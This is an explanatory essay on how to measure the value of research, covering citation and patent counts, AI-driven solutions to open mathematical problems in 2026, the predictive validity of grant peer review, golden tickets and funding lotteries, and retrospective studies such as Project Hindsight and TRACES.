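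Gao and colleagues set these weights by testing how well each measure helped to predict citations and journal prestige for 998 papers on quantum physics. They then applied the weights to every discipline, including medicine and finance. A measure therefore counts for more if it helps to predict popularity, so the other measures don't correct for popularity. A mathematician working alone also loses points for reasons unrelated to the mathematics.

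### Patents and clinical trials

Patents also cite research. *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017) traced 27 years of grants from the US National Institutes of Health. About 10% of the grants led directly to a patent, but about 30% produced papers that someone else's patent cited. Counting only the grant holders' own patents would have missed most of the connection between this research and industry.

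Patent citations differ in purpose from scientific ones, because applicants and examiners cite earlier work partly to show what was already known. A patent can therefore cite a paper that the inventor never read. Patents can also be linked to papers indirectly, through chains of citations. In 2017 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones found that about 80% of papers with at least one citation connect to a later patent in this way. This is encouraging for basic research, but a link that most cited papers have isn't much help in choosing between them. A long chain also doesn't show that the invention depended on the first paper in it.

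For medical research, analysts can check whether clinical trial reports or treatment guidelines cite a paper. A citation in a guideline is better evidence of use, because a trial report cites the research behind a treatment whether or not the treatment works. Even a failed trial may be a sign of fruitfulness, since doctors learn something from it, but it doesn't benefit patients. Other fields have no equivalent record. An AI company can adopt a safety method without publishing anything, so a count of alignment papers would miss it.

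### Measuring the question itself

All these measures apply to documents rather than questions. In astronomy, Mao had to search later papers for work on each question, with unreliable results. Mathematics is easier because well-known open problems have names, so an analyst can count the papers that mention each one.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a forum post (djbinder, 2026), ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. People and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months before December 2026. This is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the AI systems were not just finding counterexamples to conjectures that people had tried to prove.

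These figures are striking evidence about tractability. People had tried for decades to solve most of these problems, and then many became solvable within months because the tools changed. The figures are less informative about fruitfulness, because papers mention an open problem for several reasons. Some are attempts to solve it, some mention it in the introduction to explain why a smaller result is interesting, and others prove that something would follow if the problem had a particular answer.

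Only papers of this last kind show directly what an answer would be good for. The clearest case is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. Mathematicians had proved many theorems by assuming it was true. When Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, proved it on November 20, 2026 with the company's internal Claude models, all those theorems became established results. An analyst could count such conditional theorems for every open problem. The count would miss uses nobody had thought of, but it would be a better guide to the value of an answer than a count that includes every passing mention.

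Other rankings rely on opinion. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems from a pool of 1,273 by having language models from four families compare them in pairs. The criteria include how central a problem is to its field and how far it reaches into others, but also its fame. The site's uncertainty ranges show how firmly the comparisons support a rank, but not whether the models are right about importance, and the site says that the list is not a consensus of experts. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a smaller set of open problems, which the research group sorted into several tiers of significance based on mathematicians' opinions. Both rankings measure how valuable a problem seems before anyone knows what its answer will lead to.

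The distinction matters because anyone can invent an unlimited number of open problems, such as finding an extremely distant digit of pi (Tao, 2026). The great majority show no sign of leading to further insights or connections, or are too easy or too hard for anyone to learn from trying to solve them. Tao compares mathematicians to a country surrounded by ocean but short of drinking water, and worries that AI systems are using up the good problems faster than people can find new ones.

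### Was the value in the answer or in the route?

When people solve a hard problem, they usually develop new methods and definitions along the way, so it is difficult to tell whether later researchers needed the answer, the methods or the definitions. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) describes how a mathematician usually works through examples, guesses at intermediate results, finds out why the guesses are wrong, and gradually arrives at the right definitions. An AI system can now often produce a proof within hours, before anyone has done this work.

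On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, and that each result took an average of roughly three hours of ordinary computing. For some of the main results, they separately judge significance, originality, practical use and whether the result enables follow-up work. The last of these judgements is unusually close to a rating of fruitfulness.

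One of the results was a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the important points where a certain function equals zero all lie on a single line, and the October paper proved that none lies beyond a certain distance from that line. Leech and colleagues found that many other results no longer depended on an unproved assumption, that a follow-up paper had already appeared, and that four other papers in the release cited the October paper. They thought the paper less original, because its main contribution was to make two existing methods work together.

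About six weeks later, a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis superseded the October result, which the hypothesis implies. Mathematicians who want the bound can now cite the stronger theorem, so any further citations of the October paper should mostly be for its method. Its citations over the next few years could therefore give a fairly clean measure of how useful the method is, provided somebody separates the papers that use it from those that mention the episode as history.

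Researchers could do something similar for many problems at once by following each field after an AI system has solved its main problem. If people mainly valued the answer, they should soon publish results that use it. If they mainly valued the problem because it forced them to invent things, work in the field may dry up, as work on invariants did after Hilbert. The most useful comparison would be between problems the AI solved and similar ones it tried and failed to solve, which would require the company's full list of attempts. OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten results, and Tao (2026) complains that AI companies refuse to disclose their failures.

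Even with that list, the comparison would have weaknesses. AI systems may first solve the problems that need the fewest new ideas, and the routes to those solutions would probably be less valuable. People can also study an AI proof, which is itself a kind of route. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the clever new ideas in all 372 could do many new things with them. If he's right, a lack of follow-on work in the first year or two might only mean that few people have had time to read the proofs. AI systems could also do the follow-on work themselves, in which case the number of later papers would be a poor measure of human understanding.

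Tao's *Math 2.0* (2026) treats solving problems as a proxy for more valuable long-term goals, one that was largely accurate while proofs were scarce. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation" of a result, as mathematicians now get for a proof. This would reward people for working out how someone could reach an answer after a machine had supplied it. But agreeing on whether an explanation is illuminating is much harder than checking whether a proof is correct, so committees might soon count an explanation's citations instead of judging it.

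### Popularity and incentives

Citations partly measure popularity. In 1976 Derek de Solla Price proposed a model in which papers attract new citations in proportion to those they already have, so a small early lead can become a large one. This effect is hard to prove from the data, because a paper that keeps getting many citations may be benefiting from its lead or may just be useful. If some of the lead is luck, two equally good papers can end up with very different totals.

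The count also leaves out what would have happened without the work. Suppose two groups are about to publish the same discovery a month apart. The first group may get most of the citations, even though without it the discovery would have been published only a month later. Similarly, the October result about the Riemann hypothesis gave mathematicians an answer about six weeks earlier than they would otherwise have had it, however many papers eventually cite the result.

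Once a count affects careers, people change what they do to raise it. Traag reports that self-citations increased in Italy after the government introduced a new evaluation system for promotions. In Australia, Linda Butler found that researchers published more in lower-impact journals after the government began to base some university funding on publications. But Peter van den Besselaar and colleagues later studied the same case and concluded that both the amount of research and its impact had risen. The effect of such schemes is hard to isolate because other things change at the same time. Some of the influence also comes too early for these figures to show, because researchers choose which questions to study with journal prestige in mind.

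AI may be widening the gap between what raises a scientist's publication and citation counts and what is good for the field. Hao, Xu, Li and Evans (2026) examined 41.3 million papers for their *Nature* article, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a range of topics that was about 5% narrower. Follow-on engagement, which depends on how often the papers that build on a piece of research also cite one another, was 22% lower for this research.

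Scientists who take up AI early may already be more productive or better funded, so these tools probably don't explain the whole difference in citations. The result for engagement is more relevant to fruitfulness, because it suggests that papers using AI attract many separate follow-ups that are less likely to develop into a shared line of research. Someone who looked only at citation counts would have concluded that the AI papers were more fruitful.

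The number of papers is becoming harder to interpret. On October 1, 2026, arXiv, the main site where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before publication, limited each person to two submissions a month. arXiv called this a stopgap in response to AI in its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose in October, to 42,152, Times Higher Education reported in November.

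If each of these papers cites 30 others, a month's submissions contain about 1.2 million citations, twice as many as two years earlier. A paper could therefore collect twice as many citations without being any more useful. Dividing a paper's citation count by the average for its field and year removes much of this inflation, unless the extra citations go disproportionately to certain kinds of work, such as famous results or papers that an AI model can easily find.

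People could also produce the extra papers on purpose. "Paper mills" already write fake research and sell authorship to scientists, and *A new type of paper mill* (Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) cites an estimate that they account for at least 2% of submissions. Dolores-Cuenca imagines a group that trains one AI system to recognise important mathematical questions and another to try to answer them. Even if only a small percentage of the attempts succeeded, the group would have a steady supply of papers. These might be correct, and some might be useful, but the number of papers on a question would depend on how easily people could generate them.

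In *The End of Mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Litt imagines a future in which AI becomes far better than people at mathematics but progress stalls. Litt does not predict this, but the scenario is a useful test for any measure of follow-on work. Most measures in use would fail it, because counts of papers, citations and solved problems could all keep rising while progress stalled.

Incentives may also lead mathematicians to keep promising questions to themselves. Tao says that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project has reached its full potential. If mathematicians respond by withholding their questions, an analyst who counts mentions will find fewer of the newest and best ones.

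A funder with a few weeks to spare could learn more by reading the papers that cite a result than by counting them. For instance, it could pick 50 of them at random and have two people independently record whether each paper uses the result, tests it or only mentions it. The funder could then ask the people who used the result what they would have done without it. Their answers would be guesses, and some people would exaggerate to be polite, but a citation database contains no information on that question.

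## Can grant reviewers tell in advance which projects will succeed?

Citations and patents arrive too late to help funders, who have to choose projects before the research begins. Most funders ask other scientists to score the proposals, a practice known as peer review. Funders keep these scores, so researchers can check years later whether the highest-scoring projects produced the most. The scores' predictive validity is how closely they match the results. Nearly all tests of predictive validity measure results by counting papers, citations or patents, so they share the weaknesses of those counts.

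### How a panel scores and ranks proposals

Much of the evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), especially its R01 grants, which typically fund a single project for up to five years. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) describes how applications are scored. Three reviewers read each application closely and score it from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). The full committee usually discusses only the better-scoring half, and every eligible member then scores each of those applications for overall impact.

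NIH averages the scores and converts the average into a percentile, which is the percentage of the committee's applications that did as well or better, so a low percentile is good. Its institutes, such as the National Cancer Institute, then fund applications roughly in order until the money runs out. The institutes funded 17.4% of 39,337 new applications in 2007 and 2008. They funded about 95% of those in the best tenth, 57% of those between the 15th and 20th percentiles, and 3% of those between the 35th and 40th. About 15% of the grants went to applications that would not have been funded on their scores alone.

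### Do better scores go with better results?

In the largest test, published in *Science* in 2015, two economists followed 137,215 R01 grants that NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. They counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations to those papers, and the patents that acknowledged the grant or cited its papers. They compared only grants that the same committee scored in the same year, and adjusted for the applicant's earlier papers, citations, grants, experience and institution.

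A score about 10 percentile points worse was associated with 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents. The difference was larger for the most successful work, with 22% fewer papers among the most cited 0.1%. Before the economists adjusted for applicants' records, the difference in citations was about 20%, so past success explained only part of it. Reviewers apparently saw something in the proposals, or knew something about the applicants that wasn't clear from their publications.

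Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and drew a much less favourable conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. They counted a grant as a success if it had more citations than the median. The chance that a randomly chosen success had a better score than a randomly chosen failure (the AUC, or area under the curve) was 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile of zero, 17% had no citations at all.

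*Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (Lauer et al., 2015) tested how well reviewers' scores for 6,873 heart and lung grants predicted highly cited papers, defined as the most cited 10% for their topic and year. The AUC was 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Grants with better scores produced slightly more of these papers, but they also had larger budgets. The study found no relationship between a grant's score and its number of highly cited papers per million dollars.

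These results are compatible because the average difference is small compared with the variation between grants. The grants in the *Science* study had 291 citations on average, so 15% is about 44 citations. But the standard deviation was 574, and half the grants had 116 citations or fewer. A gap of 44 is easy to detect among 137,000 grants but nearly useless for predicting which of two grants will do better. NIH funds thousands of projects a year, so even a small average advantage may be worth having, but a committee has much less to gain from arguing over whether a proposal belongs at the 8th percentile or the 12th.

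The scores were most informative at the very top. The economists found the steepest relationship between scores and outcomes among the best-scored grants. Fang and colleagues found that grants at the 2nd percentile or better had significantly more citations than the rest, but that scores between the 3rd and 20th percentiles hardly distinguished one group of grants from the next. The economists also found no sign that reviewers could screen out projects whose papers would get few citations, beyond what the applicants' records already suggested.

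Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2018), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, reviewed 105 papers, 69 of them empirical. They rated only one paper in their highest class of evidence. They conclude that peer review is at best a weak predictor of later performance. Their summary calls bias against innovative research the best-supported finding about effectiveness, but their evidence table rates that finding as only "suggestive" and rates weak prediction higher. Still, they cite experimental work in which reviewers scored novel proposals lower even after the researchers controlled for quality, and doubts about feasibility did not explain the difference. If reviewers generally do this, studies of funded grants would mostly miss the damage, because many of the novel projects would never have taken place.

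### The projects that nobody funded

Researchers can usually compare scores with results only for applications that won funding. Lindner and Nakamura, who worked for the NIH centre that organises most of these reviews, illustrate the problem with a test for trainee pilots. Scores on the test had a correlation of 0.64 with success in training, but the correlation fell to 0.18 when the analysis included only the 13% of applicants with the best scores. The test was just as good, but these applicants were so alike that it could hardly distinguish them. NIH grants are similar, since 97% of funded applications had percentiles of 30 or better.

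The size of this effect for grants is unknown. In the data that Fang and colleagues used, the correlation between scores and citations was about 0.09. If scores and citations followed bell curves across all applications, a standard correction would raise this to about 0.19, which is still weak. But citations don't follow a bell curve, and nobody knows what the rejected projects would have produced.

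NIH's decisions also make reviewers' scores look less accurate than they are. Its institutes choose the few poorly scored applications that they think stand out, and then negotiate changes, so the funded project can be better than the one that reviewers scored. The economists found some evidence that the institutes choose well. The grants with percentiles worse than 50, about 1% of the total, had more citations than the trend in the rest of the data would suggest.

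*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes a partial test made possible by the American economic stimulus of 2009. The NIH heart and lung institute briefly relaxed its funding cutoff and awarded 165 grants that it would usually have rejected, alongside 458 that met the cutoff. The additional grants were shorter and smaller, but researchers found no clear difference between the two groups in citation impact per million dollars. This suggests that the institute had been turning away worthwhile projects near the cutoff. It doesn't show that those projects were as good as the others, because smaller grants may produce more per dollar whatever the quality of the project.

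Lindner and Nakamura say that a proper test would fund applications chosen at random from the whole range of scores. Funders are unlikely to spend much on proposals that their reviewers consider hopeless, but a funder could run the test on a narrower range of scores.

### Would other reviewers have chosen the same grants?

Scores can't predict much if they depend mainly on who gives them. Researchers measure this by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications, with the rest due to reviewers and chance. Averaging the scores of several reviewers raises it. If *r* is the reliability of one reviewer, the reliability of the average of *n* reviewers is:

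*n* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?* (2019), Forscher, Cox and colleagues had 412 scientists score 48 real proposals, with about 26 people reading each one. They estimated that three reviewers, the usual number at NIH, give a reliability of 0.2 for overall impact scores. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single reviewer's reliability would be about 0.08, and NIH would need 12 reviewers to reach 0.5.

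Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because they can count papers and earlier grants. For significance, the criterion closest to fruitfulness, NIH would need at least 17 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5, which weakens the case that a panel can recognise fruitful questions. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Forscher and colleagues point out that reviewers could score applicants consistently by counting publications, even if that is a poor way to judge them.

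In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated NIH's review procedure with 43 reviewers and 25 applications, and found no agreement among the reviewers. Each reviewer was fairly consistent, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, but one might give a good score to a proposal with several weaknesses while another gave a poor score to a proposal with the same number.

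Some commentators took this as proof that grant review is arbitrary. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, object that NIH had funded all 25 applications, so the reviewers were comparing proposals from roughly the best 18%. Reliability tends to fall when proposals are similar in quality, for the same reason the pilots' test seemed to get worse. Erosheva and colleagues found reliabilities above 0.6 in two datasets that covered the full range of applications. All 48 proposals in the study by Forscher and colleagues eventually won funding, half of them only after revision, so the low reliability it found may partly reflect the same problem.

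Reviewers seem to agree much more on what to reject than on what to fund. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* reports that, when judging whether an application was good enough to fund, pairs of reviewers agreed on 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. The reviewers' expertise made hardly any difference.

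The largest recent study also suggests that better reviewers would not solve the problem. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Reliability was between 0.18 and 0.29 for a single review and between 0.50 and 0.65 for an application's average score. Only 3% of the variation in disagreement came from reviewers' stable habits, so retraining a few erratic reviewers would achieve little. Experts picked by the funders for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers.

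Discussion doesn't reliably help either. Wang describes a study in which two randomly formed panels scored the same 65 proposals. The panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' scores beforehand. In 2017, Pier and colleagues found that discussion brought scores within a panel closer together but moved different panels' scores further apart. A panel that reaches agreement may therefore be more confident but no more likely to make the same choices as another panel.

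Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, estimated how much funding decisions depend on differences between panel members' scores. They used 2,705 proposals that Australia's national medical research council considered in 2009, of which it funded 620. For each proposal, they repeatedly drew a new set of scores at random from those its panel gave, so that some members' scores counted more than once and others not at all. They ranked the proposals again after each draw. Of the 620 funded proposals, 59% fell below the funding line in some of these rankings.

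The 59% includes every winner that lost in even one draw, so many of them may have lost rarely, although people often quote the figure as if most winners could easily have lost. But the members of each panel had heard the same discussion, and Graves and colleagues expected an entirely separate panel to change more of the decisions. They also found that 61% of all proposals fell below the funding line in every draw. Like the NIH evidence, this suggests that panels can identify many proposals they don't want, but have trouble choosing among the rest.

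### One reviewer's enthusiasm

Some disagreement among reviewers may be useful. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) argue that funders who average scores will favour safe projects, because novel ideas are less likely to get high ratings from everyone. One remedy is a "golden ticket", which lets a single reviewer guarantee funding for a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given each reviewer in one of its programmes a golden ticket since 2017. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) described a similar scheme in 2023.

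Earlier researchers looked for signs that disagreement among reviewers predicts success. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* examines the 227 projects funded out of 2,063 applications, and Wang reports that neither the spread nor the range of scores predicted citations. But an application that one reviewer loved and the others disliked would usually have been among the 1,836 that were not funded, so the study would have left it out.

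Wang therefore turned to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference that publishes the scores of papers it rejects. The study covers 10,625 papers rejected between 2017 and 2024, excluding 2020, when the conference used an unusual scoring scale. Most had three to five reviewers. Wang asked which of these papers the conference should have accepted if it had had a few more places, and judged the choices by citations over the next two years. Each paper was given a citation percentile among all submissions from its year.

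Wang represented a golden ticket by ranking papers on the gap between their two highest scores, after removing the part of the gap predictable from the average score and the number of reviewers. For example, a paper with scores of 8, 4 and 4 has a gap of 4, while one with scores of 6, 6 and 5 has no gap but a higher average. Wang compared this ranking with three others and with a lottery. The table shows the results when the number of extra places was 10% of accepted papers.

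| How to choose the extra papers | Citation percentile compared with a lottery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement in either direction | +1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| One unusually enthusiastic reviewer | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Choosing by the average beat choosing by one reviewer's unusual enthusiasm by 7.75 percentile points (interval 4.35 to 11.09). The average was even more useful when places were scarce, beating the lottery by 10.7 points with only 1% more places.

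Choosing by unusual enthusiasm did about as well as a lottery. Wang treated two methods as equivalent if their difference was very likely to be smaller than 5 points, and the comparison met this standard with 10% more places but not with 5% more. Wang set the 5-point limit after seeing preliminary results, which somewhat weakens the claim of equivalence. The advantage of choosing by average score doesn't depend on that limit.

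Choosing papers by their highest single score worked almost as well as choosing them by their average. This complicates the case against golden tickets, because a reviewer with one ticket might simply use it on a favourite. But papers with one very high score tend to have good averages too, and once Wang allowed for the average, the highest score no longer gave a clear advantage. Wang also matched pairs of papers with the same average and number of reviewers, where only one paper had a score good enough for acceptance. In the 698 pairs with citation data for both papers, the difference was 0.17 points. If grants are similar, a funder could get the same benefit more simply by lowering its funding line.

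Wang could find later citations for only 69.8% of the rejected papers. The average score kept its advantage under three assumptions about the rest, including that they all ranked last in citations. But no assumption can rule out that the missing papers were the ones a lone supporter was right about.

Percentiles are also poor at identifying breakthroughs, because a paper that transforms its field can score at most 100, hardly more than one that is merely popular. Supporters of golden tickets could accept many failures in return for one such paper, and comparing average percentiles would not detect the benefit.

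### From conference papers to grants

The main advantage of studying conference papers is that it avoids the problem Lindner and Nakamura described. A rejected paper can still be published elsewhere, so researchers can see how it did, whereas a rejected grant proposal often leaves nothing to measure.

But a paper's reviewers can see the results, while grant reviewers must also guess whether the project will work. The study therefore tests judgements of finished work, and the average score could be a worse guide to proposals. An enthusiastic reviewer might also be more valuable when nobody knows the result. For instance, one reviewer may know that a technique has just become practical, which matters less once the research has shown that it works.

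Wang also applied a rule to scores that reviewers had given for another purpose. A reviewer with a single golden ticket would probably think hard about where to use it, and might consider something not reflected in a score. Funding would also change the outcome, because it pays for the project.

Even so, the study gives some reason to doubt a lone enthusiast on a grant panel. Individual grant scores have low reliability, so an unusually high one will often be due to chance. Lone enthusiasts may also be common. In four sections of a Swiss funding call, 22% of the unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who voted to place them above the funding line. A funder that supported every such proposal would soon run out of money, so reviewers could have only a few tickets, and much would depend on how carefully they used them.

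### Lotteries, fairness and workload

If panels can recognise weak proposals but not rank the good ones, a funder could run a partial lottery, screening out the weak proposals and drawing lots among the rest. This assumes only that reviewers can't tell the remaining proposals apart, which is weaker than Jamie Shaw's principle that all proposals in basic science are equally promising. Fang and colleagues suggested that NIH could choose at random within the best 20%, but their results for applications at the 2nd percentile or better suggest exempting the very best from the draw.

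The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, began a partial lottery for its small research grants in 2022. Its fellows check whether each application meets a quality threshold, and the academy draws the winners at random from the roughly 60% that do. According to the academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), the share of awards going to researchers of Asian or British Asian heritage rose from 11% to 17%, and the share going to Black researchers from 2% to 3%.

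These changes closely matched changes in who applied. Researchers of Asian or British Asian heritage made 13% of the applications before the trial and 19% during it, and their share of awards also rose by six percentage points. The lottery may have encouraged more people to apply, which would be worthwhile in itself, but the figures are weak evidence that the old panels were biased. The academy also had no comparison group, so some of the change might have happened without the lottery.

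The director of the Leverhulme Trust, which helps fund the grants, says the trial has reduced the burden on reviewers. But the number of applications rose from about 600 to over 1,100 in the latest round. Applicants are therefore spending more time in total, unless the time needed to write each application has fallen by nearly half.

Most of the cost of a typical grant competition is applicants' time. Graves and colleagues put the total cost of the Australian round at A$47.9 million, of which applicants bore 85% and reviewers 9%. The median researcher in their small survey had spent 22 days on a proposal, or about 180 years of work over the whole round. A lottery that still requires full proposals would save little of that time. To reduce the total substantially, a funder would need to ask for shorter proposals or hold the draw before applicants write the full version.

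Other reforms can also redistribute work without reducing it. *Applicants as reviewers* compares two ways to assess 140 proposals. It reports that applicants who scored one another's proposals spent about 5.6 hours each, half as long as the members of a conventional panel. But there were many more applicants than panel members, and they spent 1,763 hours in total, compared with 279 for the panel. The average scores were similar, although the panel scored only the 70 proposals on its shortlist.

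### Do the alternatives produce better research?

Evidence about fairness or workload doesn't show that a selection method finds better projects. The British Academy doesn't yet know how its lottery has affected research, partly because its grants last up to two years. It has extended the trial to 2028 to find out.

New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for longer. It screens applications for its Explorer Grants and then draws lots, and Wang reports that applicants favour this by about two to one. Winners and losers differ only by chance, so if the winners later do better, the grant is probably the reason. That comparison would show the effect of the money, but not whether a panel would have picked better projects from the same pool. To find that out, the council would have to let a panel choose some of the grants and draw lots for others.

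Another approach is to let one well-informed person decide. At ARPA-E, the US government's agency for advanced energy research, programme directors choose projects after seeing the reviews. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney found that the directors favour proposals that reviewers disagreed about or described as creative. In Wang's summary, these choices did not significantly reduce short-term performance. This is mildly encouraging, as is the success of the poorly scored grants that NIH's institutes chose to fund. But the ARPA-E finding shows only that the directors took more risks without obvious harm. Any benefits may take much longer to appear.

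A funder can also choose people and let them decide what to work on. In 2011 Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, with similarly accomplished scientists who had NIH grants. The institute supports people for years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. Its investigators produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than the NIH-funded scientists. Wang calls this the clearest evidence that a funding rule can increase the rate of exceptional work.

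It's hard to know how much of this came from the freedom. The institute picks its investigators carefully, and its selectors may have noticed promise that the researchers could not match for. Its generous support may also have helped. The approach also requires people with a record to judge. Reviewers agree more about investigators than about any other criterion, but Forscher and colleagues warn that relying on past grants and publications can create a winner-take-all system. In the *Science* study, review scores predicted results even among applicants with similar records, which is a reason not to ignore proposals.

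The NSF may soon provide better evidence. In September 2026 it announced an Office of Metascience (the study of how science works), and its fiscal 2027 budget request proposes trials of golden tickets across the foundation. Wang notes that the proposal doesn't include an evaluation of the results. The NSF could add one by dividing its extra awards at random among three methods: golden tickets, the next-best average scores and a lottery.

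Such a trial would have to be large if the NSF judged it by citation counts. If those counts varied as much as they did in the *Science* study, the NSF would need about 2,700 grants per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15% difference. Citation percentiles vary much less, and about 180 grants per method would be enough to detect a gap of 7.75 points like the one Wang found. But percentiles would hide the rare breakthroughs that golden tickets are meant to find, so the NSF could reject the idea after the smaller trial without having tested its main purpose.

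## How do funders trace what past research led to?

Funders start from something useful, such as a missile or a medicine, and work out which research it came from. This is more common than running trials of how they choose grants, which few funders do. In the late 1960s, two US government agencies traced research this way and reached opposite conclusions about research with no practical goal.

### Project Hindsight

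The US Defense Department began Project Hindsight in 1965, partly to answer people who questioned its research spending. Teams of scientists and engineers studied 20 weapon systems and other military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. According to the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), each team compared the equipment with an older design that did roughly the same job and listed the advances that only the newer one used. The team then interviewed people to trace each advance back to whoever had the idea.

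The teams counted "events", each of which was a new idea together with the scientific or engineering work that tested it. One component might depend on a long chain of events. The teams documented 710 events, all since the Second World War. Sherwin and Isenson, who led the project, summarised the results in *Science* in 1967. They classified 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected science, meaning research that was not part of a programme with a practical mission. In nearly 95% of the events, the researchers were responding to a recognised defence need.

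The method was almost bound to give undirected science a low share. The teams looked only at what differed between the old and new equipment, so they left out any science that both relied on. If they had counted every use of Newton's laws or Maxwell's equations, these would have far outnumbered the recent events. They also traced research back only to 1945, although undirected research could take 20 years or more to reach a weapon, compared with a median of nine years for basic research aimed at a specific problem. Sherwin and Isenson accepted that their results did not cast doubt on the value of undirected science over 50 years or more.

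The count also gave every event the same weight, which makes a share of events a poor measure of a share of value. An advance in transistors counted the same as a better part for a missile launcher. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering observed that weapons seldom used recent basic research directly, but that the value was comparatively great when they did, as in solid-state electronics.

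### TRACES and the choice of period

The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, commissioned *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) from a research institute in Chicago. The study covers five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memories) and matrix isolation (a way to study unstable molecules by trapping them in a frozen solid).

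The researchers traced some of these histories back to the 1850s. They followed ferrites from work on crystal chemistry in 1895, through magnetic theory, ceramics and telecommunications, to the computers of the early 1950s. They found about 340 events. About 70% were "non-mission" research, which scientists had done for the sake of knowledge without special regard for its uses. Another 20% were research for a particular application, and 10% were development. The researchers concluded that all five innovations originated in non-mission research.

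Twenty years before an innovation, 70% of the non-mission events had already happened, but only 38% of the mission-oriented ones. We can use these percentages to estimate what the researchers would have found if they had looked back less far. The table starts with 100 events and assumes that all the development work took place in the last ten years before the innovation.

| Period before the innovation | Non-mission events | Other events | Non-mission share |
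|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Last 30 years | 49 | 26 | 66% |
| Last 20 years | 21 | 22 | 48% |
| Last 10 years | 11 | 18 | 37% |

Stopping at 20 years would have cut the non-mission share from 70% to about half, which would have changed the study's message. But half is still far above 0.3%, so the length of the period can't be the whole explanation.

Different definitions probably explain much of the remaining gap. Hindsight's teams classified developing a new material as technology if someone needed it for a particular function. The TRACES researchers could have classified similar work as non-mission research if the scientists seemed mainly curious about the material. Each innovation's team also made its own classifications. The two studies also chose different kinds of technology. An improved missile depends less on new science than the first electron microscope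 did, because its designers start from a missile that already works.

Each agency got a result that suited its own kind of research. A funder can't use either result to decide how to divide its money. If researchers look back far enough, they will find basic science behind almost any technology, including those that failed.

### Heart and lung medicine

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published a more ambitious study in *Science* in 1976. They asked physicians to choose the ten most important clinical advances in heart and lung medicine over the previous 30 years, such as open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. With the help of consultants, they listed 137 bodies of knowledge that these advances had required. Open-heart surgery, for instance, required a way to stop blood from clotting in the machine that pumped it.

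Comroe and Dripps then picked 529 key papers and found that 41% reported work that was not clinically oriented at the time. They counted a paper as clinically oriented if its authors expressed even a brief interest in a disease, so the 41% had no evident medical aim. They also classed nearly 62% of the papers as basic research, meaning they investigated how something in the body works, whether or not the authors had a disease in mind. Either figure could be used to argue for basic research.

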